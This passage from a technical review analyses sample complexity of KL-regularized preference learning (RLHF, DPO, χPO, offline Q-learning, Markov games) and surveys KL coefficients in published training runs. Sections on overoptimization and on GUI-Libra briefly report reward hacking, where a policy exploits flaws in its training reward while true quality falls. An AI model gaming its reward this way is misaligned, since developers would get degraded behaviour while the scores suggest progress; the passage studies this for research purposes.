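If both dimensions equal d, the DPO bound is smaller when n is above d/β². With d = 1,000 and β = 0.1, that threshold is 100,000 comparisons. Nika and colleagues concluded that RLHF is better with little data and DPO with a lot. They also noted that RLHF could set β to zero to remove the error that regularization adds, because its statistical error does not depend on β. DPO cannot set β to zero. Its best β is of order √(d_P/n), which brings its error back to order √(d_P/n).

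The difference in rates comes from the analysis. By the Gibbs formula, every policy corresponds to a reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. If the two methods can represent the same policies, they maximize the same likelihood and, with exact optimization, output the same policy, so their error rates must be the same. When log N is about d, the first-order and second-order bounds also meet at the threshold d/β². Wu and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood has a regularized gap of order 1/n, although their constant is exponential in 1/β.

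The remaining difference between the two methods is how they depend on dimension. With the second-order bound, the number of labels needed is proportional to d_R/(βε) for a reward model and d_P/(βε) for DPO. If 100 features determine the reward but the policy class has 10,000 parameters, the reward model needs far fewer labels. Nika and colleagues expected such differences mainly in problems with several decision steps, where the reward can be much simpler than the policy.

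They also considered rewards that the linear class cannot represent. If the best linear reward is wrong by at most ζ, their bound for RLHF gains an error of 2ζ that more data does not remove. For DPO, the extra error is at most the smaller of 2ζ and a term proportional to β, so it can vanish if β shrinks as the amount of data grows. This difference matters less for the regularized gap, where the permanent error for a reward model is only of order ζ²/β, as in online learning with a misspecified reward class.

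## Problems with several decision steps

A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), but the bandit model treats the whole response as one choice. For plain text generation, this simplification loses nothing. Suppose each token is a separate decision, and the *state* is the prompt plus the text so far. The next state is always the current one with the chosen token added, so the learner already knows how states follow one another. The penalties also agree. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

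log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ log[ π(next token | text so far) / π_ref(next token | text so far) ].

The token-level KL penalties, averaged over responses from π, therefore add up to the response-level KL divergence. For example, 500 tokens with an average penalty of 0.01 each give a divergence of 5. The token-level and response-level views have the same objective and best policy, so the earlier label counts apply.

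In tool use and dialogue, by contrast, the next state depends on a reply that the model does not write, such as search results or a user's answer, and the learner does not know how likely each reply is. These unknown probabilities cancel in the log-ratio, so the penalty still depends only on the model's own tokens. But the Gibbs formula no longer works for whole transcripts, because a policy cannot make favorable replies to a given query or question more likely.

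Suppose a model can use a reliable tool, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or an unreliable one, which gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The reference policy uses each half the time, and β = 0.1. If we reweighted whole transcripts by exp(r/β), 98% of them would use the unreliable tool and it would almost always succeed, which no policy can achieve. The policy that maximizes J depends on the average rewards, 0.5 and 0.3, so it uses the reliable tool 88% of the time. According to Liu, learning the reweighted distribution takes a number of samples exponential in H/β, where H is the number of steps, while learning the policy that maximizes J takes only polynomially many.

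### From rewards to long-run values

The standard model for such problems is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the learner sees a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a random next state s′. The objective J is the expected total reward minus β times the sum of the KL penalties over all steps.

The reward's role in the Gibbs formula now belongs to Q*(s, a), the reward for an action plus the best regularized value the learner can achieve afterwards:

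Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V*(s′) ], where V*(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q*(s, a)/β ).

V* is the β log Z of the one-step problem, and the best policy in each state is the Gibbs policy for Q*. The regularized gap becomes a sum of one-step gaps along the learner's own path:

**J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_π[ Σ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ) ].**

If the learner uses an estimate Q̂, its loss at each step is about Var(Q̂ − Q*)/(2β), so the loss is still quadratic in the error. But Q* depends on all later steps, so errors about those steps also affect earlier decisions. The number of samples therefore depends on H as well as on β and ε.

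### The first fast rate with several steps

The first such result came from work on exploration. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, looked for a policy whose path through an unknown environment is as unpredictable as possible. Their algorithm, RL-Explore-Ent, works as follows:

1. For every state and step, run a standard learning algorithm with a reward only for reaching that state at that step.
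2. Mix the policies from these runs and collect new trajectories with the mixture.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the new trajectories and compute the best policy for the estimated environment.

With S states and A actions, this takes on the order of H⁸S⁴A/ε trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. Tiapkin and colleagues add that the method also works for ordinary rewards with an entropy bonus of weight β, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy up to a constant. The number of trajectories is then of order

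**H⁸S⁴A/(βε).**

The proof relies on V* being a smooth function of Q*. Adding a small error to Q* changes V* by the average error under the policy plus a quadratic remainder, and only the remainders contribute to the final loss.

A simpler algorithm in the same paper needs about H³SA/ε² trajectories for the same objective. Because the fast rate contains high powers of H and S, it requires fewer trajectories only when ε is below β/(H⁵S³), which is 10⁻⁹ for ten states, ten steps and β = 0.1. Tiapkin and colleagues conjectured that the best possible rate is H²SA/(βε).

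### Switching policies one step at a time

Counting states is impossible when each state is a long transcript, so Zhao and colleagues extended their optimistic bandit algorithm, KL-UCB, to general classes of candidate Q-functions. In each episode, the extended algorithm, KL-LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step. At each step, it uses least squares to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, adds an exploration bonus, and computes the current state's value from the formula for V*. It then plays the Gibbs policy for the estimates with the bonus included.

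The usual analysis of such algorithms compares the values of the best and learned policies and adds up the prediction errors over the steps. This gives a first-order bound. Zhao and colleagues instead change the policy gradually. Let π^(h) be the policy that follows the learned policy π̂ for the first h steps and the optimal policy π* afterwards. Then π^(0) is π*, π^(H) is π̂, and

J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σ [ J(π^(h)) − J(π^(h+1)) ], summed from h = 0 to H − 1.

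Two neighboring policies in this sum differ at a single step. Both follow π̂ before that step and π* after it, so their values differ by the gap of a one-step problem with Q* as the reward. When the estimates are optimistic, the bandit argument bounds this gap by the mean squared error of Q̂ under π̂, divided by β.

The error of Q̂ at one step is at most the sum of the expected prediction errors from that step onwards. Squaring a sum of up to H errors costs a factor of H by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and adding up the H one-step gaps costs another. The regret over T episodes is of order

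**(H²/β) · d · log(N·T·H),**

where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions for all H steps and N counts the candidate functions, including possible bonuses. If every step is equally complex, d itself grows like H, so the bound grows like H³. It also assumes that Q* lies between 0 and 1. If each step can pay a reward of up to 1, Q* can be as large as H, and converting the units at a fixed β multiplies the bound by another H².

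Longer tasks also require smaller prediction errors before the second-order bound improves on the first-order bound. Suppose each of the H steps has a prediction error of e in the same direction. The first-order bound is He, while the squared errors of Q̂ add up to about H³e²/3, so the second-order bound is H³e²/(3β). The second-order bound is smaller only when e is below about 3β/H². At β = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.003 for 10 steps and 0.00003 for 100 steps.

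The algorithm needs *Bellman completeness*, a stronger assumption than realizability. For every candidate function at the next step, the class must contain the function that gives the current reward plus the expected next value under that candidate. Adding functions to a class can break completeness, because the class must then also contain the function that each new candidate produces.

### The exact dependence on the horizon

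Liu determined the best possible dependence on the effective number of steps, H = 1/(1 − γ), for a learner with a *generative model*. Rewards t steps ahead count with weight γ^t. A generative model can draw a next state for any state and action on request, such as a software sandbox that can restore any saved state. There are K state-action pairs, and the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1.

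The learner draws the same number of samples for each pair, estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies, and outputs the best regularized policy for the estimated environment. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples needed is of order

**K·H³/( ε · max{ε, β} ),**

plus a smaller term KH. The bound does not depend on the reference policy, since the generative model can supply data on actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Liu also proves that no algorithm can do better when ε is below a constant times min{H, H²/β}, even if it chooses each sample after seeing the previous ones. As in the one-step problem, some limit on ε is necessary, because the reference policy's gap is at most H³/(8β). When β is larger than about H, the right answer between H²/β and H³/β is still unknown.

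The best earlier guarantee was the smaller of KH³/ε² and KH⁵/(βε), so the fast 1/ε rate helped only when ε was below β/H². Ignoring constants, with H = 20, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the earlier guarantee required about 800,000 samples per pair, and the new one requires 80,000. KL regularization therefore improves the dependence on ε without worsening the dependence on H.

### How the proof saves a factor of H

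Let Δ = Q̂ − Q*, and let n be the number of samples per pair. In the worst case, Δ² is of order H³/n. The simple argument adds this error over the H effective steps, giving a loss of order H⁴/(βn). But the errors at successive steps are related, because each one includes errors about later steps.

Let ξ(s, a) be the sampling error in the estimated average value of the next state, and let g = V̂ − V* be the error in the value of a state. Then Δ(s, a) = ξ(s, a) + E[g(s′)], leaving out discounting. Along a path of the learner's policy, define two surprises at each step:

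- u is Δ for the chosen action minus its average over the policy's actions.
- w is g for the next state minus its expected value before the transition.

Adding up the definitions along the path, most terms cancel, which leaves

**Σ (u + w) = Σ ξ − Σ (one-step losses) − g(first state).**

Each surprise has mean zero given everything before it, so the surprises form a *martingale difference sequence* and are uncorrelated. The mean square of the left-hand side is therefore the sum of the mean squares of all the surprises. The mean square of u is the variance of Δ over actions, which determines the loss, so the sum of these variances is at most the mean square of the right-hand side.

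That mean square is only of order H³/n. The sampling variance of ξ is the variance of V*(s′) divided by n. Because the total reward lies between 0 and H, the variances of V*(s′) along a path add up to only about H², so the expected sum of ξ² is of order H²/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of ξ is at most H times the sum of ξ², which gives the remaining factor of H. Liu shows that the other terms do not change the order once n is large enough. Dividing by β gives a loss of order H³/(βn).

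### Repeated visits

The lower bound shows why the remaining H³ is unavoidable. Two actions lead to two loops, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it. The probability of leaving is of order 1/H per step and differs slightly between the loops. A difference of δ in this probability changes the total reward by about H²δ, but the learner cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 1/√(Hn). With H = 40 and n = 10,000, the learner can miss a difference of 0.16 percentage points, which changes the total reward by about 2.5. Applying the earlier log cosh calculation to these two actions gives both rates.

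The loops are hard because the process returns to the same state about H times, so the same sampling error affects the value at each visit. Liu proves that if a path never visits an uncertain state-action pair twice, the loss for large n is only of order H²/(βn).

Simulations with β = 1 and horizons from 20 to 320 agree with both results. With the loops, the loss multiplied by βn grew like H^3.02. For the second case, Liu replaced each loop with a chain of distinct states and calculated the constant that determines the loss for large n. This constant grew like H^2.06.

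The H² result seems to apply to dialogue, where the state includes the full history and never repeats, but K then counts every possible history, so the bound is useless without some way to generalize between histories. Liu's theorem also leaves out function approximation and exploration. It assumes that the rewards are known and the transitions are not, while the reverse is true in text generation. A tool-using model trained on human judgments would have to learn both the transitions and the rewards.

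Liu also found that equal sampling can be wasteful. The best allocation takes more samples where the next state is most uncertain and has the most influence on the optimal policy's decisions. In three simulated problems, this allocation reduced the loss by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.6. The allocation depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a practical method would first have to estimate it.

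### Offline data and Q-learning

An offline learner cannot request the transitions it needs. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* analyses a simple algorithm for this case. Q-learning goes through recorded transitions one at a time and moves the estimate for the observed state and action towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The regularized version, KLQ, calculates that value with the formula for V* instead of taking the highest estimate. Its sample complexity is of order

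exp( H(H + 1)/β ) · H⁸SAC*/(βε),

where C* now compares how often the optimal policy and the data reach each state and action.

The exponential factor comes from comparing the learned policy with the optimal one. With L steps left, estimates of Q* lie between 0 and L, so the proof bounds the ratio between the two policies by exp(2L/β). Multiplying these bounds for L = 1 to H gives exp(H(H + 1)/β), or about 10⁴⁸ for H = 10 and β = 1. Setting β = H² would keep the factor small but make the task nearly trivial. For H = 10 and β = 100, applying Hoeffding's lemma at each step shows that no policy can improve J by more than 0.48 over the reference policy, out of a maximum total reward of 10.

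The second algorithm, KLPQ, removes the exponential factor through pessimism. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each update and never lowers an estimate. With high probability, all its estimates stay below Q* and can only move closer. One can then measure the errors under the optimal policy, as for KL-PCB in the bandit case, and the sample complexity falls to H⁷SAC*/(βε).

The next table shows when each fast rate becomes smaller than the corresponding 1/ε² rate, leaving out constants and logarithms. The example has ten states, ten actions, ten steps and β = 0.1. The second row is a 2024 result by Tiapkin and colleagues, as Liu reports it. The offline comparison is rough because its 1/ε² rate applies to reward without the KL term and to a different optimal policy.

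| Setting | Fast rate | Better when ε is below | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 2023 | H⁸S⁴A/(βε) | β/(H⁵S³) | 10⁻⁹ |
| Online, 2024 | H⁵S²A/(βε) | β/(H²S) | 10⁻⁴ |
| Generative model, before Liu | KH⁵/(βε) | β/H² | 10⁻³ |
| Generative model, Liu | KH³/(βε) | β | 0.1 |
| Offline, KLPQ | H⁷SAC*/(βε) | β/(H³A) | 10⁻⁵ |

Liu knew of no earlier β-dependent lower bound for MDPs. The high powers of H in the online and offline rows may therefore be artifacts of the proofs, as they were with a generative model.

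### Games with several steps

Some alignment methods train a model by self-play, which theorists describe as a game between two policies, each with a KL penalty. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends logarithmic regret to such games when they have several steps and one player's gain is the other's loss.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the *duality gap* falls like 1/n when learning from n recorded games. This gap is the total the two players could gain if each switched to the best response to the other. The learner estimates the Q-function by least squares, working backwards from the last step, and needs no pessimism. A practical version replaces the exact equilibrium at each step with T self-play updates, which adds an error that falls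 like 1/√T.

The coverage requirement is stricter than for a single learner. The data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the opponent might use, because otherwise the learner could not tell whether an opponent can exploit its policy. Leaving out pessimism may also have a drawback here, as it does for KLQ. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* notes that exponential factors can accumulate over the steps in this analysis too.

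## What a small regularized gap says about reward

The fast rate bounds a policy's shortfall in J, which includes the KL penalty. Someone who cares only about reward can object that fewer labels are enough because J is an easier target, and that learning to earn reward is as hard as before. Zhao, Ji and colleagues and Ji, Zhao and colleagues both divide the literature by whether results are about J or plain reward. Much of the earlier theory on KL-regularized algorithms used plain reward, for which the lower bound remains 1/ε².

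### From the regularized gap to reward

We can test the objection by comparing the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π°, such as one that always gives the best response. Let ε be the regularized gap of π̂. No policy has a higher J than π*, so J(π°) is at most J(π̂) + ε. Writing out J on both sides gives

E_π°[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ ε + β · KL(π°‖π_ref) − β · KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The last term is never positive, and dropping it leaves

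**E_π°[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ ε + β · KL(π°‖π_ref).**

The guarantee is therefore weaker against policies further from the reference. If π° always gives a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the second term at β = 0.1 is 1.38. This is larger than the range of rewards, so the bound is useless.

The bound can also be very loose. In the earlier three-response example at β = 0.1, a policy that always answers C earns 0.011 more reward than the optimal regularized policy, but the bound is 0.23. Keeping the dropped term reduces the bound to 0.014. A developer can estimate that term without labels by sampling from the trained policy.

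The bound can't be improved much in the worst case. Suppose one response is better than all the others by Δ and has a reference probability of e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 148. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of 5 from the reference policy, so the bound allows a reward loss of 5β even if the learner finds π* exactly. When Δ is about 3.9β, π* loses 2.9β.

### The best β brings back the slow rate

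Let k be the divergence of π° from the reference policy, and suppose the regularized gap after n labels is c/(βn), where c covers the size of the reward class and the quality of the data. The raw reward gap is then at most

c/(βn) + βk.

A larger β reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at β = √(c/(nk)), and its minimum is 2√(ck/n). The error again falls like 1/√n, so reaching a raw reward gap of ε takes 4ck/ε² labels.

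With c = 10, k = 5 and n = 10,000, the terms are:

| β | Regularized gap, c/(βn) | Cost of the penalty, βk | Bound on the raw reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.005 | 1.005 |

At β = 0.1, the learner has nearly solved the regularized problem, but the guarantee about reward is weak and more labels barely improve it. To guarantee a raw reward gap of 0.01 this way, the learner would need two million labels and a β of 0.001.

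The calculation treats c as fixed, but c can grow as β falls. In the result of Ji, Di and colleagues for finitely many responses, c is proportional to the coverage coefficient C*, which rises as the optimal regularized policy moves towards the best response. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability 1 in 148, C* can rise to 148. If c also rose to 148, the bound at β = 0.014 would be 1.12 instead of 0.14.

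For most comparison policies, the slow rate gives the better bound. In the same analysis, Ji, Di and colleagues also bound the regularized gap by about √(c/n), which is 0.032 in the example. When k is at least 1, the β that minimizes the sum is no larger than √(c/n), so the problem is in the slow regime. Using the slow-rate bound at that β gives a total of about 0.10 instead of 0.14, and reducing β further, with c fixed, brings the total towards 0.032.

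The fast rate can help when π° is close to the reference policy. For k = 0.01, the minimized bound is a fifth of √(c/n). But this improves only the constant, and the two-response problem shows that no method can do better than 1/√n in general. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and π° gives the better response 60% of the time, so k is only 0.02. If the rewards differ by order 1/√n, the learner cannot tell which response π° favors, and in at least one of the two cases it must lose reward of order √(k/n).

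The same conversion applies to online learning, where ordinary regret is at most the regularized regret plus βkT. With K responses and regularized regret of order K log²T/β, the best choice of β gives an ordinary regret bound of order √(kKT) · log T. This is consistent with the earlier warning from Ji, Zhao and colleagues that low regularized regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret.

### Using a penalty only to learn reward

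A KL penalty can still help an algorithm whose only goal is reward. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) analyses such an algorithm for problems with several decision steps. The algorithm repeatedly updates its value estimates, with one penalty for moving away from the *previous* policy and another for low entropy. Because the previous policy changes at every update, the final policy can be far from the starting policy.

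The first penalty makes each new policy depend on a weighted sum of all past value estimates, so independent sampling errors partly cancel. For small enough ε, the algorithm needs on the order of KH³/ε² samples, where K is now the number of state-action pairs and H is the effective number of steps. Standard Q-learning needs on the order of KH⁴/ε² to estimate the values equally well. The penalties therefore help remove a factor of H, but the dependence on ε is still the slow 1/ε² rate. Kozuno and colleagues let the weights of both penalties shrink to zero in a fixed ratio, so the penalties do not lower the final policy's reward.

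With a fixed reference policy, the developer has to choose β small enough to avoid that sacrifice, which brings back the slow rate. For a uniform reference policy and A actions, Liu puts the required β at about ε/(H log A). Liu's bound then becomes KH³/ε², which agrees with Kozuno and colleagues' result.

Using a regularized algorithm in this way can require many samples if its bound is loose. The offline algorithm KLPQ needs H⁷SAC*/(βε) samples for S states and A actions. Setting β to ε/(H log A) makes this H⁸SAC* log A/ε². According to *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, an existing algorithm for plain reward needs only H⁴SC*/ε² for small ε, about 230,000 times fewer when H and A are both 10. As before, this comparison is rough because the optimal policies differ. The paper attributes the extra factor of A to the regularized policy's randomness, since the data may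 have to cover several actions in each state.

### When a KL penalty fails to protect reward

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) make a stronger criticism in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent *overoptimization*, where a policy's true quality falls during training while its score from the reward model keeps rising. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak to prevent this when the data cover some good policies but not all policies.

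Their example has one prompt and four responses:

- The safe response has a reward of 1/2, and the reference policy gives it half the time.
- Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/(2n).
- A poor response has a reward of 0 and takes up the remaining probability.

The only unknown is which of the two rare responses is good. The learner receives n comparisons between responses from the reference policy. When n is large, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

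No learner can reliably find the best response here, but a learner should be able to match the safe response's reward. A Gibbs policy based on the wrong estimate may do worse. The overrated response is n times rarer than the safe one under the reference policy, but the Gibbs policy multiplies its odds relative to the safe one by exp(1/(2β)). The overrated response therefore becomes more likely than the safe one once β is below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.054 for n = 10,000.

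The following table shows the results of choosing the wrong reward function at n = 10,000. Its last two columns use a penalty that adds the χ² divergence to KL, with the same β for both.

| β | KL: probability of the overrated response | KL: reward lost against the safe response | χ² + KL: probability of the overrated response | χ² + KL: reward lost against the safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
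| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.011 | 0.03% | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.34 | 0.05% | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.24% | 0.0012 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0.012 |

In this example, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 works well. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second, equally common prompt, where the safe response is only slightly better than the others. On that prompt, a large β makes the policy give the worse responses too often. If the safe response's advantage is 0.07, every β above 0.054 loses at least 0.015 of reward there, even with a perfect reward estimate. A smaller β risks the failure shown in the table for the first prompt.

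If the advantage on the second prompt is chosen according to n, the loss is provably at least of order 1/log n with constant probability for every β. Increasing n from 10,000 to 100 million only halves 1/log n, whereas 1/√n falls by a factor of 100.

DPO also fails in this example, because it outputs the same Gibbs policy. Some researchers have proposed adding a term to DPO that favors responses from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues show that this does not help here, because both candidate policies score the same on that term.

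The fast-rate theorems do not rule out this failure. At β = 0.01, the optimal regularized policy π* nearly always gives the good rare response, so C* is about 20,000, and a useful bound needs more than 10,000 labels. The safe policy is well covered, with a density ratio of only 2, but the theorems require coverage of π*.

The failure also depends on using a plain reward estimate. Suppose that the learner is pessimistic, so its estimate r̂ is never above the true reward r. Its Gibbs policy then satisfies

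E_π°[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ E_π°[r − r̂] + βk,

which involves the reward error only under π°. The safe response appears in about half of the data, so its reward estimate is accurate. Letting β shrink then gives a slow-rate guarantee against any well-covered policy. Xiong and colleagues and Zhao, Ji and colleagues use pessimism of this kind. Huang and colleagues object that nobody can compute the required uncertainty estimates faithfully for a large language model.

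### χ² preference optimization

Huang and colleagues instead choose a penalty that measures the uncertainty itself. For a policy π, let

C̄(π) = E_π[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

be its average density ratio, which equals one plus twice the χ² divergence from the reference policy. Let e² be the mean squared error of the reward estimate under the reference policy. In a simplified version with numerical scores, the learner maximizes E_π[r̂] − β · C̄(π), and the argument has four steps:

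1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under any policy π is at most e·√C̄(π).
2. Since π̂ maximizes the penalized estimate, π° can beat it in *estimated* reward by at most β · C̄(π°) − β · C̄(π̂).
3. Adding the reward errors under both policies bounds the difference in true reward by e√C̄(π°) + β · C̄(π°) + [ e√C̄(π̂) − β · C̄(π̂) ].
4. The expression in square brackets is at most e²/(4β), however large C̄(π̂) is.

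With β = e/(2√C̄(π°)), the total is 2e√C̄(π°). Since e² is of order (log N)/n, reaching a raw reward gap of ε takes on the order of C̄(π°) · (log N)/ε² labels. The 1/ε² rate is slow, which is unavoidable for raw reward, but only the comparison policy needs to be well covered.

Step 4 fails for a KL penalty because a policy can have a small KL divergence but a very large average density ratio. The policy in the earlier example has a KL divergence of only 0.09, but its density ratio is 22,000 for one response, so C̄ is about 221. The reward error under that policy can be 15 times e, even though the KL penalty is very small.

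χ² preference optimization, or χPO, implements this idea with a small change to DPO. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response, up to a constant for each prompt. χPO replaces it with

β · [ π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) ].

The first term comes from the χ² divergence and the second from KL. The KL term keeps every response's probability positive, so the policy still determines the reward. Huang and colleagues show that the weight on the KL term barely affects the guarantee. They also clip large differences between the rewards of two responses.

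When the labels are comparisons and rewards have a range of R, Huang and colleagues' bound on the number of labels has an additional factor that grows like e^(4R), ignoring powers of R. The best β also depends on the coverage of π°, which the developer does not know, and they do not know how to find the best β from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n gives a guarantee against every policy at once, but the error is then proportional to C̄(π°) instead of its square root.

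The table gives win rates against a baseline for χPO and DPO on a summarization task, averaged over three runs. The experiment used a language model with one billion parameters, and GPT-4o was the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is much less sensitive to a small β or long training, as the theory predicts. At the best setting for each method, the difference of 0.7 percentage points is within the noise. χPO also applies a stronger penalty at the same β, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference model. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is more robust, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

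### When the regularized objective is the right target

Xiong and colleagues reject the objection's premise. They argue that maximizing reward is often not enough, because a generative model should also produce varied output and stay faithful to what it learned before. The policy that maximizes reward is typically deterministic and does badly at both. If staying near the reference model is valuable in itself, J is the right objective and the saving in labels is real.

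The regularized gap also says something about reward alone. In the first inequality above, if π° is no further from the reference policy than π̂ is, the two KL terms add up to at most zero and

**E_π°[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ ε.**

The learned policy's true reward is therefore within ε of the highest that any policy no further from the reference can earn. With a fixed β and good coverage, this guarantee holds at the fast rate. It does not extend to π*, which may be further from the reference and earn more reward.

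A developer with a fixed limit on the divergence can use the same result by fitting the reward model and then adjusting β until the policy reaches the limit. The second-order bound holds for whatever β results. But if the estimated rewards are nearly equal, the policy reaches the limit only at a very small β, and the rate is slow again.

Evidence that a KL penalty improves training does not by itself show that J is the right target. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, compares runs with and without a small KL penalty. The training reward rose almost identically in both, but evaluation performance got worse without the penalty. The paper describes this as reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in the reward it is trained on. The penalty helped in these runs because the training reward was unreliable. That reason does not apply to J, which contains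 the true reward.

To tell the two purposes apart, one can ask what the developer would do with ten times as many labels. If the penalty only guards against errors in the reward model, a more accurate model should allow a smaller β. The calculation above reduces β in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of labels grows like 1/ε². If the developer would keep β the same because a given departure from the reference model is still just as undesirable, β measures how much the developer objects to that departure, and the relevant count is 1/(βε). With β = 0.1 and rewards from 0 to 1, the developer would give up half the reward range to avoid a KL divergence of 5.

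## Whether the bounds help choose the coefficient in practice

The fast rate saves labels only when the target accuracy ε is below β. Many recent training runs use a β of 0.001 or less, or no KL penalty, so it is unclear how much the bounds can help a developer choose β.

### Coefficients in published training runs

In runs that train on human preferences, the reward is usually the score of a reward model fitted to comparisons, so reward differences are log-odds of preference. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 on this scale, with a per-token penalty. In a sweep over β, they got the best results between 0.01 and 0.02 and poor ones at 0 and 2. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their DPO experiments and 0.5 for summarization. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a replication of earlier work on summarization, used 0.05. (PPO is proximal policy optimization, the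 reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues also used.) *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's early assistant, reports a much smaller coefficient of 0.001 and adds that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Many newer runs train models to reason on problems with known answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model, and *Through the Valley* (2025) reports 0.0001 for small models. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) uses 0.001, as does a PPO run with a learned reward model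 in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), which trains a model to retrieve information, uses 0.04.

Other developers dropped the penalty. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DAPO, Dr. GRPO, MiMo and three other projects trained without it, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it, and both groups reported good results. *GrepSeek* (2026), *DeepTool* (2026) and the main runs of *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) also omitted it.

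The last column of the following table is exp(1/β), the factor by which a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses under the Gibbs policy.

| Run | β | Reward scale | exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, summarization | 0.5 | Log-odds of preference | 7.4 |
| Rafailov and colleagues, other tasks | 0.1 | Log-odds of preference | 22,000 |
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 0.05 | Log-odds of preference | 5 × 10⁸ |
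| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | Log-odds of preference | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Anthropic's assistant | 0.001 | Log-odds of preference | 10⁴³⁴ |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32-billion-parameter model | 0.001 | 0 or 1, normalized | 10⁴³⁴ |
| *Through the Valley* | 0.0001 | 0 or 1, normalized | 10⁴³⁴³ |

Learned rewards can have a range R well above 1, which makes the bound exp(R/β) on density ratios even larger. At β = 0.02 and R = 5, R/β is 250 and the bound is about 10¹⁰⁹.

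For right-or-wrong rewards, R is 1 and the bound is far too loose. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, the Gibbs policy can make a correct response at most 1/p times as likely, however small β is. For a problem the model solves once in 16 tries, the density ratio is at most 16. A policy can always solve that problem with a penalty of only β log 16, or about 0.003 at β = 0.001, so J is almost the same as accuracy.

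The nominal coefficient also depends on how the algorithm scales the reward and the penalty. GRPO implementations often average the penalty over tokens. The loss function in *DeepTool* divides both the reward term and the penalty by the total number of tokens, so averaging does not change their relative weight. Normalizing the rewards does change it. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, which is about √(p(1 − p)) for right-or-wrong rewards with success rate p. Multiplying β by this standard deviation converts it to the original reward scale. For p = 1/16, a coefficient of 0.001 becomes 0.00024.

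The fast rate matters in practice only if a plausible ε lies below β. With right-or-wrong rewards, an ε of 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy. At β = 0.001, the fast rate starts only below a tenth of a percentage point, or half a problem on a 500-problem test. With preference rewards, a difference of ε between two nearly equal responses changes the win rate by about ε/4, so the fast rate starts below about half a percentage point of win rate for β = 0.02 and 2.5 points for β = 0.1. Of the coefficients in the table, only the two DPO values, and perhaps 0.05, leave much room for a useful ε below β.

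### Why the bounds cannot select β

The fast-rate bound, (log N)/(βε), falls as β rises, so choosing β by this bound alone would always lead to a larger value. The bound falls because a stronger penalty makes the target easier to reach. With a strong enough penalty, even the unchanged reference policy meets it.

A developer can use the bounds to estimate how the label requirement changes with β, but not to decide how much reward to give up to stay close to the reference model. Choosing β to minimize the earlier bound on raw reward balances the two, but that β depends on coverage and the size of the reward class, which developers do not know.

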